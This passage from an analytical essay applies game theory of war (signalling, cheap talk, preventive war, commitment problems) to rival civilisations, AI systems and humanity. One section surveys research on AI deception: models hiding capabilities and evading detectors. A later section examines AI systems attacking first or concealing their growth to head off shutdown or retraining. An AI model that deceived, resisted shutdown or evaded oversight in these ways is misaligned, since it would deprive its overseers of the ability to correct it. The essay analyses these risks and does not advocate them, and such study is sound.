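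When each side knew the other's aims, a selfish strong civilisation always attacked, at both levels. A level-1 civilisation with the moral objection attacked more often the surer it was that the other would overtake it. A level-2 civilisation with the same objection modelled its rival more deeply and never attacked, because it worked out that the rival, once ahead, would gain nothing by destroying a neighbour that could no longer threaten it.

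Kuusela and Roy then made each side think that the other had a 50 per cent chance of being selfish. The strong civilisation now attacked in up to about 23 per cent of trials when it was fairly sure of being overtaken, although the margin of error was nearly 25 percentage points. The paper's title attributes the attacks to higher-order reasoning, but this test had no level-1 comparison, and only the uncertainty about aims had changed since the peaceful result. The set-up also favoured attack, since strikes arrived instantly and always destroyed a weaker target.

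### Witnesses and survivors

An attack also changes what others think of the attacker. Moehler's *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (2009) notes the objection to Hobbes that someone who always attacks first becomes known as especially dangerous, so others have reason to eliminate that person before anyone else.

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, applies the lessons of the Cold War to strikes between civilisations and argues that deterrence would probably restrain even irrationally aggressive ones. Ou's arithmetic shows how strong deterrence could be. In the basic model, a successful strike ends the danger. If the victim instead has hidden weapons that survive and are as likely to destroy the attacker as any other strike, the attacker's risk rises by *q*², the same amount that the outside punisher adds in Ou's counterexample. Waiting then becomes the better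 choice however frightened the agent is.

An attacker may also not know how many other agents are watching. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen earlier treatments of the decision to strike and found that ten assume a known set of players, an assumption Dam drops. In one example, an agent knows that its neighbour will attack it at every later step. If nobody else acts, the agent can expect to survive 2.63 steps out of three if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. But an unseen third party might destroy the neighbour whatever the agent does, and help the agent if it held back or attack it if it struck. Striking is certain to be the better choice only if the agent estimates the chance that any unseen party acts at 44.5 per cent or less. Over two hundred later steps, that limit falls to 3.9 per cent.

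Dam's result does not support restraint in general, because unseen parties might just as well reward a strike. The advice to hold back has a similar limit. But the result does undermine any argument, including the inevitability claim, that derives a duty to strike first from facts about the neighbour alone.

### What greater intelligence would move

More intelligence affects the danger of a first strike by changing the quantities that determine the strike threshold. The number of levels at which an agent can reason is not one of these quantities. Some of the changes raise the danger and others lower it.

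The most important variable is *q*. Better reconnaissance and weapons raise it, while better defences, dispersal and concealment lower it. The attacker in A. Nobody's scenario has mapped every backup of its victim, which puts *q* close to 1 and the threshold close to zero, so almost any suspicion justifies an attack. The argument depends more on that assumption about weapons than on the impossibility of trust. If greater intelligence helped defenders more than attackers and brought *q* below about 0.45, the same suspicions would favour waiting.

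Greater capability probably lowers *K*, what an attacker loses by striking. This hardly matters between equals when extinction is at stake, but in Ou's simulation *K* determined whether the strong destroyed the weak.

Greater intelligence could raise or lower the base threat. Agents that are better at reading others' aims can rule out hostility more often, unless concealment improves faster. Faster technical progress raises the chance that a harmless neighbour becomes dangerous. But reducing the base threat from 0.1 to zero only moves the boundary for risk dominance from 0.45 to 0.5. Predicting actions would help more than reading aims, because at *q* = 0.7 even two agents that are certain of each other's good intentions could both strike if each expects the other to act on its fear.

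Similar designs would bring agents' thresholds for attacking closer together. Fear then could not spread gradually from the jumpier agents to the calmer ones, so it would either stay at the level of the base threat or spread to everyone at once. Better sensors would make a secret attack harder and therefore less attractive, though better stealth would have the opposite effect.

Noisy observation would still be dangerous even if the agents' private estimates of *q* were more accurate. If two agents took their estimate from the same source, and both knew this, they could both refrain from attacking at *q* = 0.7, because neither would need to guess what the other had seen.

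## Private information and deception: whether better liars destroy trust

Uncertainty can start wars through misjudged demands as well as through fear of attack. An agent that does not know how strong or determined its rival is may demand too much, and then have to fight when the rival refuses. The inevitability claim implies that this danger grows as agents become better liars, since each could hide its weaknesses and fake any sign of goodwill.

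### The risk in a greedy offer

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and both know that each would win a war with probability 0.5. War would reduce A's payoff by 0.1. It would reduce B's by 0.05 if B is tough and by 0.35 if B is weak, and only B knows which it is. A makes one final offer, and war follows if B refuses. B accepts any offer at least as good as fighting, which is worth 0.45 to a tough B and 0.15 to a weak one.

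| A's offer to B | If B is weak | If B is tough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Peace, A keeps 0.55 | Peace, A keeps 0.55 |
| 0.15 | Peace, A keeps 0.85 | War, worth 0.40 to A |

Let *w* be the chance that B is weak. The low offer is worth 0.85*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) to A on average, which is more than 0.55 when *w* is above one third. A then makes the low offer, and war follows whenever B is tough. Political scientists call this the risk–return trade-off.

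If A could predict B's type perfectly, A would offer 0.45 to a tough B and 0.15 to a weak one, and they would never fight. A would take all the benefit. A weak B would lose the extra 0.3 it gets when A plays safe, so it has good reason to keep A from learning its type.

Slightly better prediction can have the opposite effect. If *w* is 0.3, A plays safe and there is no war. Suppose A then gains a spy whose reports lower its estimate to 0.1 half the time and raise it to 0.5 the other half. When the estimate rises to 0.5, A makes the low offer, and half the time B is tough and fights. The spy has raised the chance of war from zero to 25 per cent, but A is still better off on average with the spy than without.

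### Why words do not help

B cannot solve the problem by claiming to be tough, because a weak B would claim the same. Fearon proves more generally that if B loses nothing by making an announcement and A does not choose its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the announcement does not change the risk of war.

Fearon's example is the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, because Russia had reason to give such a warning whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To hide how firmly his country backed Austria's plans, Germany's chancellor avoided asking London directly what Britain would do, and the British foreign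 secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on the sender's payoff. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information cheap talk can convey. In a simple version of their model, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and a decision-maker wants to choose an action that matches it. The adviser wants the action to be 0.1 higher than the number. The decision-maker cannot trust an exact report, because the adviser would exaggerate.

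A vague report can still be honest. Suppose the adviser says only whether the number is below or above 0.3, and the decision-maker responds with the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who sees exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both. One who sees a lower number prefers 0.15, and one who sees a higher number prefers 0.65, so neither gains by lying. If the adviser's bias is only 0.05, the adviser can honestly send three different messages, but if it is 0.25 or more, the messages convey no information.

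So the value of talk depends on how far the two sides' interests diverge. In the bargaining example, every B wants the largest offer it can get, so talk is useless. In the arms race that Baliga and Sjöström studied, the agents' interests overlapped enough for "hawk" and "dove" to be informative.

The speakers in these models are already perfect liars, since they can send any message without penalty or risk of exposure. Better lying therefore cannot make cheap talk less reliable than the models assume, and even so the models do not predict inevitable war. In the bargaining example, war happens only if A thinks B is likely enough to be weak and B is actually tough. Better lying can do more to reduce the reliability of evidence that was previously hard to fake.

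### Signals that a hostile agent would not pay for

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how a difficult act can be convincing when words are not. If a degree is easier for able workers to obtain, employers can treat it as evidence of ability, even if it teaches nothing useful. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) applies the idea to reassurance between states. A state that wants peace can make a concession so large that an aggressor would be unwilling to copy it.

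Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to any agent, and that an agent can earn trust by scrapping some of its weapons. A friendly agent loses 4 by doing this, because it had little use for them, and a hostile agent loses 12, because it had planned an attack. With the value of trust included, the friendly agent ends up 6 better off and the hostile one would end up 2 worse off. Only friendly agents therefore scrap their weapons, so observers can rely on the signal.

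Now suppose that hostile agents learn to hide some of the weapons they claim to have scrapped, which reduces their loss from sending the signal to 6. A hostile agent then makes a net gain of 4 by sending it. Both kinds of agent send the signal, so observers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

Trust can survive at this point, because observers return to their earlier beliefs. In the stag hunt described earlier, an agent should hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will. If nine in ten agents are friendly and friendly agents hold back, that condition is met without any signal.

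Friendly agents can also send a larger signal. If they scrap twice as many weapons, and all the losses double, a friendly agent loses 8 and a hostile one 12. The signal works again, but the friendly agent now gains only 2. To deter imitation, a friendly agent has to give up at least 10 multiplied by the ratio of its own loss to the hostile agent's. Better deception has raised this minimum from 3.3 to 6.7. Trust therefore requires larger sacrifices as deception improves, and signalling fails completely only when a hostile agent loses no more by faking the signal than a friendly agent loses by sending it honestly.

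It fails sooner if hostile agents value trust more, perhaps because they can profit by betraying it. If trust is worth 20 to a hostile agent, the minimum rises to 13.3, which is more than a friendly agent gains from being trusted.

Better detection has the opposite effect, even when it is imperfect. Faking the original signal now lowers a hostile agent's payoff by 6. If an agent caught faking also loses the trust and a further 10, faking stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught is above one in five.

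Signalling toughness is more dangerous than signalling friendliness. States can show resolve by mobilising troops, signing alliances or making threats that their leaders would be embarrassed to back down from. Fearon points out that such an act is informative only if a less determined state would be reluctant to copy it, usually for fear of starting a war. A rational state may therefore run a real risk of war to prove that it would fight.

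### Proof and the meaning of silence

An agent that can prove a fact does not need others to trust its word. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that the ability to prove private information can force almost everyone to reveal it. Suppose five sellers have goods worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and buyers who see no proof of a good's quality pay the average value of all the unproved goods. That price is 3 at first, so the sellers with goods worth 4 and 5 prove their quality. The average of the rest falls to 2, so the seller with the good worth 3 does the same. The price then falls to 1.5, the seller with the good worth 2 offers proof, and buyers can work out that the only seller who hasn't has the worst good.

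This process relies on buyers drawing the right conclusion from silence, not on anyone's honesty, so better reasoning should make it work more smoothly. The suspicion behind the inevitability claim also becomes useful here, because agents that assume the worst about anyone who stays silent give others a reason to speak.

It can fail for several reasons. Some facts, such as an agent's future intentions, may be impossible to prove. If observers are unsure whether an agent has any proof to offer, they cannot tell whether a silent agent is hiding something or just has no proof. Providing proof may also use up resources. Even a small loss matters in the bargaining example, because if B proves that it is tough, A offers it 0.45, which is no more than B expects from war. A gains 0.15 from avoiding the war, so it could promise B a little extra in return for proof, but B would have to believe the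 promise.

Proving that you have an advantage can also destroy it. In Fearon's example, Russia's leaders in 1904 were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately, and he had better information, including excellent intelligence on Russian weaknesses in the region. Japan's government would have accepted a compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, Russia could have prepared for the attack. AI systems might be able to reveal one fact without revealing others, for example by letting others inspect part of their source code.

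### What no negotiation can guarantee

Some negotiations would still fail however well the two sides designed them. The best-known result of this kind, proved by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite in 1983, concerns a buyer and a seller who each know only what a good is worth to themselves. The buyer has reason to understate its value and the seller to overstate it. If the possible values overlap, so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can ensure that they trade whenever both could benefit.

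War is a different problem because some peaceful division is always better for both sides than fighting. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), ask whether any form of negotiation could guarantee peace if either side remains free to reject a deal and fight. A result called the revelation principle shows that any outcome of any negotiation could also come from a procedure in which both sides report their private information and neither gains by lying, so Fey and Ramsay only need to check procedures of this kind.

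When the only secret is how much each side would lose by fighting, peace is always achievable, because the two sides can divide the prize according to their known chances of winning. In the bargaining example, A and B would take half each, which is better than war for A and for both types of B. The war in that example therefore required both secrecy and A's power to make a final offer. A would not willingly give up that power for an equal split, because it can always get 0.55 by making a safe offer.

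Fey and Ramsay also prove that a procedure that never leads to war must give tough agents the same average share as weak ones, because otherwise weak agents would pretend to be tough. Tough agents can therefore get a larger average share only if the procedure carries some risk of war.

Secrets about strength are harder to deal with. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, the strong beat the weak 90 per cent of the time, and equally matched sides have even chances. A strong side that does not know its opponent's type expects to win 70 per cent of the time. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a strong side expects to get 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, of the prize by fighting, and will not accept less. A procedure that never leads to war cannot give weak sides a smaller share than strong ones, because weak sides would otherwise claim to be strong. It would have to give each side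 at least 0.56, which adds up to more than the whole prize.

Bester and Wärneryd (2006) analyse this situation in *Conflict and the Social Contract*. By their formula, no procedure can guarantee peace in this example unless war would destroy at least 29 per cent of the prize. If war would destroy more than half, an equal split always works. Fey and Ramsay reach a similar result for agreements that either side can reject at any stage, and show that a subsidy from a third party can solve the problem. In the example, the third party would have to add 0.12 to the prize.

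These theorems rule out a guarantee of peace, but they do not imply that war is likely. If only one side in ten is strong, a strong side expects to win 86 per cent of the time, and peace can be guaranteed only if war would destroy at least 42 per cent of the prize. But two strong sides would meet in only one dispute in a hundred.

The agents in these models already reason perfectly, so extra intelligence can help only by changing the situation they face. Bester and Wärneryd show that more accurate information about an opponent's strength makes peace easier to guarantee when extra strength brings diminishing returns. More precise weapons could make peace harder to guarantee, because a war that destroys less of the prize is more attractive to strong agents.

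### When both sides expect to win

Two sides can also fail to agree because both are confident of winning. If each is certain of victory and expects to lose a fifth of the prize's value by fighting, each will demand at least 0.8 of the prize. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin with this kind of disagreement about relative strength, which later writers call mutual optimism.

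Fearon notes that fully rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of how a war would go. Two general staffs might study the same armies and disagree because the question is too complicated for them, but better reasoning should remove that source of disagreement. They could still disagree because each side has secret information. Even then, each side knows that the other has secrets too, and should wonder why its opponent is so willing to fight.

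*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) illustrates this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, both get nothing. A naive player would agree to play after rolling a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob plays only with those numbers, Alice can at best tie when she has a 4, so she should refuse. Bob can reason the same way, which leaves only 5s and 6s. A player with a 5 can now at best tie, so they should refuse too. Two players with 6s would tie and still pay the fee, so nobody ever plays.

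Fey and Ramsay prove that war works the same way under certain conditions. The two sides must have a common prior, the same beliefs before either learned anything in secret. War must happen only if both stand firm, and both must know when it is about to begin. Under these conditions, mutual optimism cannot cause a war, even if both sides tend to ignore bad news. Reasoning about the other side's reasoning prevents a fight here, although it could cause one in the dark forest.

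The result depends heavily on each side being able to refuse to fight. Slantchev and Tarar object in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that this assumption lets one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. Unlike a dice game, which Alice can refuse to play with Bob, an attack doesn't require the victim's consent.

Slantchev and Tarar return to the final offer, but now the side making it doesn't know how strong its opponent is. Suppose the opponent wins a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. By their formula, the side making the offer chooses the smaller one when it thinks the chance of facing a strong opponent is 60 per cent or less. A weak opponent accepts that offer, but a strong one fights. War therefore breaks out only when one side is confident enough that its opponent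 is weak and the opponent knows itself to be strong. Slantchev and Tarar count this as mutual optimism.

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay argue that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. The dispute is mostly about what to call the cause, since both pairs of authors accept that private information can lead to war. The final-offer model is the better guide for agents that can attack without the other side's consent. The dice game still shows that confidence based on private information should weaken when an equally rational opponent is eager to fight.

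### The race between deceiving and detecting

Agents in the models above draw every correct conclusion from what they see, but real agents miss some, and an agent that reasons more deeply than its opponent may be able to manipulate that opponent. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that model each other to different depths, as Kuusela and Roy's civilisations did. An agent in this framework cannot correctly model anyone who reasons more deeply than it does, so it can be deceived in ways it cannot understand.

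A shallower agent can still notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues gave such agents a way to compare an opponent's behaviour with what they would expect from any opponent they could model. When the two did not match, the agent stopped relying on its beliefs about the opponent and acted defensively. In one test, a sender repeatedly proposed how to divide some money, and the receiver could reject a proposal and leave both with nothing. The threat of rejection made exploitation less profitable, and the money was divided more equally. However, an agent with an oversensitive detector sees deception where there is none, and might start the conflicts it was trying to avoid.

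Stefan Sarkadi and others have described an arms race in theory of mind. Deeper modelling of other minds helps agents see through deceivers, which puts pressure on the deceivers to reason more deeply too. But the race may level off. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, cite evidence that reasoning beyond the second level ("what you think I think") brings little further benefit. They limited their own agents to that level and rewarded some of them for actions that would mislead others about which team they were on. The rewarded agents deceived the others and played better as a result.

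Whether deception persists depends on agents' motives as well as their skill. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, summarise a finding by Sarkadi and Lewis that deception is evolutionarily stable when agents care about doing better than others, but not when they care only about their own payoff. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if rare alternatives cannot displace it once it is common. An agent that cares only about its own payoff stops deceiving when deception becomes unprofitable, but one that wants to beat its rivals will accept a loss if they lose more. Song and colleagues think that deterring such an agent is probably impossible. The same competitive preferences removed the bargaining range in Clifton's account of conflict, so they also leave fewer deals for honest agents to find.

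Song and colleagues' own simulations use these competitive payoffs. Each of 900 agents is a deceiver, a truth-teller or an investigator, and tends to copy others that are doing better. Investigators are honest but lose 0.25 by checking what others tell them. A deceiver gains 0.5, minus the cost of deceiving, when it deceives an honest agent that does not check. When that cost is 0.4, the population cycles among the three strategies, because deceivers beat truth-tellers, investigators beat deceivers, and truth-tellers beat investigators by not checking.

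Better lying would reduce the payoff an agent loses by deceiving. If that loss falls below 0.25, deceivers beat investigators as well as truth-tellers. If it rises above 0.5, truth-tellers beat everyone. Deception therefore wins outright only when lying lowers an agent's payoff less than checking does, and making checking easier would help honest agents as much as making lying harder.

Song and colleagues then added agents that never changed their strategy. When 13 per cent of agents on a square grid always told the truth, deceivers made up about 85 per cent of the rest, because they always had someone to deceive. When 29 per cent always investigated, truth-tellers made up about 66 per cent of the rest. Adding more of either kind weakened its effect. Honest agents that never check what they hear can therefore make a population less trustworthy.

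### Deception by current AI systems

Deception is already a practical problem with AI systems. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys research in which models fabricate statements, leave out unfavourable information, misrepresent their goals or hide what they can do. Under its definition, an AI system deceives if its signals give someone a false belief, that person acts reasonably on the belief, and the action benefits the system, whether or not the system intends to mislead. An ordinary factual error does not count, because the system gains nothing from it.

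The survey traces deception to three factors. Training can create an incentive to deceive, for example by rewarding a system for appearing to do what its developers want. The system must also be able to understand its situation and make and carry out a plan. Finally, something must trigger the behaviour, such as weak supervision, unfamiliar conditions or pressure to succeed. Chen and colleagues conclude that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when triggered, and that removing deception would damage a model's core intelligence.

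The second conclusion does not follow from the three factors. If deception needs an incentive, a capable system without one could be honest, and the survey recommends better training objectives as a remedy. Its warning about an arms race is more persuasive, because training that penalises the deception developers can detect may leave behind deception they cannot detect, which would be easier to get away with.

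Developers also have tools that no government has had against a rival. They can question a model repeatedly under varied conditions, check its answers for consistency and search its internal activity for patterns linked to deception. According to the survey, existing methods still don't reliably find or remove deception, and models may learn to evade them. But as the signalling example showed, a detector that catches only some fakers can be enough to deter faking if the penalty for getting caught is severe. Two rival AI systems would benefit in the same way only if each allowed the other this kind of access.

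## Growing and unequal power: why a rising agent's promises may not be believed

Two sides that hide nothing from each other and don't fear a surprise attack may still fight if one of them is getting stronger. The declining side expects its rival to reopen any bargain once the balance of power has shifted, so it may prefer to attack while it can still win. This is called preventive war, and it differs from the pre-emptive strikes discussed earlier because the attacker need not think the other side plans to attack.

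The claim that conflict is inevitable is most convincing here, because a rising agent would gain by breaking the promise that peace requires. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell works out how far power has to shift before this incentive leads to war.

### A deal that both sides want

Suppose a declining side, D, and a rising side, R, have two prizes to divide, one today and one tomorrow, each worth 1. The winner of a war today takes both prizes, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. D would win today with probability 0.8, so war is worth 1.5 to D and 0.3 to R. Peace preserves the full 2, so any deal that gives D between 1.5 and 1.7 would leave both sides better off than war. D could, for example, take all of today's prize and 0.6 of tomorrow's.

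Now suppose D's chance of winning will fall to 0.3 tomorrow. A war over the remaining prize will then be worth only 0.2 to D, so R can offer 0.2 instead of the promised 0.6, and D will accept. D can therefore expect at most 1.2 from peace. War today is worth 1.5, so D attacks, and R gets 0.3 instead of the 0.4 it would have had under the deal.

If D's chance of winning will fall only to 0.7, it can expect 0.6 tomorrow. Peace is then worth up to 1.6, so D does not attack. D attacks only if its chance will fall below 0.6. If D rather than R makes the final offer tomorrow, peace is worth up to 1.4 in the first case and 1.8 in the second, so D still attacks in the first case and not in the second.

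Neither side has lied or miscalculated. R may sincerely intend to keep its promise, but D has no way to hold R to it. Better prediction would not prevent the attack, since D attacks because it correctly predicts what R will do. If D cared only about today, it would accept the whole of today's prize instead of attacking.

### Powell's condition

Powell generalises this example. To prevent an attack today, R can give up the whole of today's prize and whatever will be left in future after R has taken as much as it could win by fighting. If that is less than D could win by fighting now, D attacks. This happens when

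*δM*<sub>R</sub>(*t* + 1) − *M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*) > *B* − [*M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>D</sub>(*t*)]

Here *M*<sub>R</sub> and *M*<sub>D</sub> are what R and D can each secure by fighting, *B* is the present value of everything there is to divide, and *δ* is the weight they give to the next period compared with this one. The left side of the condition is the growth in what R can secure by fighting, and the right side is what R and D together save by not fighting. In the example, with *δ* equal to 1, R's war payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.6 and peace saves 0.2, so the condition holds. If D's chance falls only to 0.7, the condition fails because R's war payoff drops to 0.2, with only one prize left to fight over.

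The condition is simpler when both sides are very patient and divide a prize in every period indefinitely. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the total and R's chance of winning rises once, by *Δ*, D attacks when *Δ*(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If war would destroy a fifth of the total, the rise has to be more than 25 percentage points for D to attack, and if war would destroy half, no rise is large enough.

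Powell shows that first-strike advantages can cause war in the same way. A side that talks instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power towards the rival. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are dividing. If striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, then under any settlement at least one side would gain by attacking first.

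Disputes over things that confer power, such as high ground, also fit the pattern. In a model of Fearon's, a state that gives up land becomes weaker and so has to give up more, but it never fights as long as each small concession shifts the balance of power only slightly. War can break out when the next piece of land contains something like a mountain pass, because giving it up would shift the balance sharply.

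War can also break out without any shift in power. Deterring an attack uses up resources every year, and a state may prefer one war to bearing that expense for ever. If two patient states together spend 22 per cent of their resources on arms, and a war would destroy 20 per cent, at least one of them would rather fight. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

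### Speed, unevenness and level

The simpler condition depends on how much R's chance of winning changes, not on R's starting strength. A weak agent that is about to leap ahead is therefore in more danger of a preventive attack than a strong one that has stopped growing. Growth causes this problem when it is uneven. If both sides become ten times as capable at the same rate, their chances of winning need not change.

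The speed of the shift matters because a slow one gives the rising side more opportunities to make concessions that keep the peace. Suppose there are four prizes instead of two, and D's chance of winning again starts at 0.8 and ends at 0.3. If the whole drop comes right after the first prize, war today is worth 3.1 to D and peace at most 1.8, so D attacks. The table shows a slower decline to the same end point.

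| Period | D's chance of winning | Value of war to D | Share that R offers D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 3.10 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.12 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 1.14 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Each offer is just enough to make peace as good as war for D, and none exceeds the whole prize. R gets 0.9 in total, compared with 0.7 from the war that sudden growth would have caused. A rising agent can therefore gain by slowing its own growth, provided that others can verify the slowdown.

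The more the sides care about the future, the slower the shift must be to avoid war. With two prizes at stake, D can tolerate an initial fall of 20 percentage points. With a hundred, it can tolerate only about 0.2 points, because the concessions R can make now are tiny compared with what D stands to lose later. Looking further ahead can therefore make war more likely. This also suggests that AI systems whose goals have no time limit would be especially hard to satisfy with concessions.

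### Preventive war in the laboratory

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested almost the same situation on students in Nanjing. Each pair had ten tokens to divide in each of two stages. The rising player made an offer, and the declining player either accepted it or fought for all twenty tokens, which cost each player five tokens. The declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning in the first stage and a 30 per cent chance in the second. Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth eleven tokens on average to the declining player, but the rising player could credibly offer only that stage's ten.

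In theory the declining player should always have attacked in the first stage, but it did so in only 56.6 per cent of rounds. The researchers then changed one feature at a time:

| Version | Rounds with a first-stage attack | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 56.6% | War |
| Declining player starts with a 70% chance of winning | 41.0% | Peace |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | 44.3% | Peace |
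| Same partner for all 20 rounds | 37.4% | War |
| Two minutes of chat before each round | 28.9% | War |

The smaller shift in power and the binding offer both reduced fighting, as the theory predicts, but neither came close to eliminating it. Even when offers were binding, rising players in 42 per cent of rounds offered fewer than the 11 tokens needed to match the value of war. When they offered enough, declining players still attacked in 32 per cent of rounds, so some of the fighting had other causes.

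Distrust was justified, since rising players who reached the second stage of the original game offered an average of about half a token. When rising players could announce a second offer in advance without being bound by it, the announcements had no detectable effect on whether the declining player attacked. Chat nevertheless reduced fighting more than binding offers did, perhaps because it helped pairs settle on an equal split.

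The experiment supports the direction of the effect Powell predicts better than it supports his sharp dividing line. Only the declining player could start a war, and the stakes were a few yuan. Quek (2015) also reports laboratory tests that support rationalist theories of war, and compares the results with Japan's decisions before the Pacific War. Abbink and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Tingley that found more preventive wars when players gave more weight to the future.

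### Humanity as the declining side

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies these ideas to AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan strategically and are roughly as powerful as humanity. Humanity would be the declining side, and might wage preventive war by shutting the systems down or retraining them. The systems could foresee this and attack first, or hide how fast they were improving.

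Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift in power. More data and computing power improve AI models predictably, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may speed up the research that improves them. Under Powell's condition, predictable growth is the least dangerous of these unless it is also very fast. A sudden jump in a test score matters only if it changes who would win a conflict. Self-improvement is the most worrying because it could compress many small shifts into one large one.

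AI capabilities are also hard to measure. No formula converts a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory, and there has been no war between humans and AI to learn from. Goldstein uses this mainly to explain why the two sides might disagree about who would win, but the uncertainty also affects preventive war. In the two-prize example, suppose D does not know whether its chance of winning will fall to 0.3 or stay at 0.8. D attacks if it thinks the fall is more than 40 per cent likely, so war can happen even when its chance would have stayed at 0.8.

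Goldstein recommends better measurement, but its effect depends on what D already believes. If D thinks the fall is 50 per cent likely, it attacks, and a perfect forecast would prevent that war half the time. If D thinks the fall is 30 per cent likely, it keeps the peace, and a perfect forecast would cause a war three times in ten. Goldstein's proposal to limit the growth of AI capabilities avoids this drawback by making the shift smaller.

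Some disputes between humans and AI would be about sources of power. AI systems might want the right to improve themselves, and humans might want an off-switch for those systems. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right would cause a limited shift in power. But Fearon's model of territory suggests that bargaining can handle limited shifts, so a staged right to self-improvement might be workable. An off-switch is more like a strategic mountain pass, which shifts the balance of power abruptly when it changes hands.

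Goldstein's last argument concerns how far a war would escalate. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. This is a stag hunt, in which a side should hold back only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that the other will too. Human enemies have often kept wars limited with the help of focal points, limits that stand out to both sides without discussion, such as a shoreline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons.

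Many of these limits work because both sides have similar things to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians that we could spare in return for their sparing ours, and their data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory, separating civilian from military systems, and publishing lists that match each human city with a cluster of AI computers.

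The lack of shared vulnerabilities is a problem, but AI systems that learn from human writing would at least know which limits people tend to recognise, and the two sides could negotiate limits explicitly. The prospect of an unlimited war also raises *d*, so a larger shift in power is needed before a preventive attack makes sense.

### Legal rights as a commitment

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under today's law humans and AI systems would probably face a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting means destroying or permanently disempowering the other side. They propose to change this by giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have.

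These rights would let the two sides make many small trades, so that each would have something to lose by attacking. An earlier version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little to promote human safety. Such a right gives neither side a reason to value the other's continued existence.

Economic dependence can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by lowering the payoff for attacking a peaceful neighbour, which fell from 5 to 3 in the tables near the start. This works only if each side depends on the other. If humans rely on AI but AI does not rely on humans, the payoff falls to 3 only for humans. Whatever humans do, the AI still does better by attacking, and humans, knowing this, attack too.

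Dependence can also change over time. An early system may need its developer's computers, electricity and technicians, so attacking the developer would be self-defeating. If it later gains robots or other partners to maintain its hardware, the stag hunt can turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. Humans may foresee this and act before it happens. Trade therefore offers less protection if the AI will soon stop needing it.

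A stronger side can also take most of the future gains from trade. In the two-prize example, suppose peaceful trade gives D an extra 0.2 each day. Tomorrow R can cut its offer from 0.2 to nothing, because trade alone makes peace as good as war for D. Only today's gain therefore adds to what D expects from peace, raising it from 1.2 to 1.4, which is still less than the 1.5 D expects from war.

Property rights could prevent R from taking those gains if someone enforced them. At first, humans control the courts and can repeal the rights, so an AI system has reason to doubt that they will last. Later, the AI may be strong enough to ignore the courts, so humans have reason to doubt that it will respect the rights. Rights are most useful as a commitment when neither side could easily abandon the law, perhaps because many companies, governments and AI systems rely on it to deal with one another.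 Such rights give both sides more to lose by fighting, but they do not slow the shift in power.

### Rival states and the race for advanced AI

States could face the same problem with each other before any AI system acts on its own behalf. The first state to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) might gain an advantage that no coalition could overcome. It might invent new weapons, outgrow every other economy or find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. It could then break earlier treaties without fear of punishment.

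If the leading state could guarantee that it would share the benefits and leave other governments alone, its rivals would probably accept the technology rather than risk nuclear war. Without such a guarantee, they have a reason to attack first. Secrecy makes this worse, because satellites can locate data centres but can't show which algorithms are running inside them.

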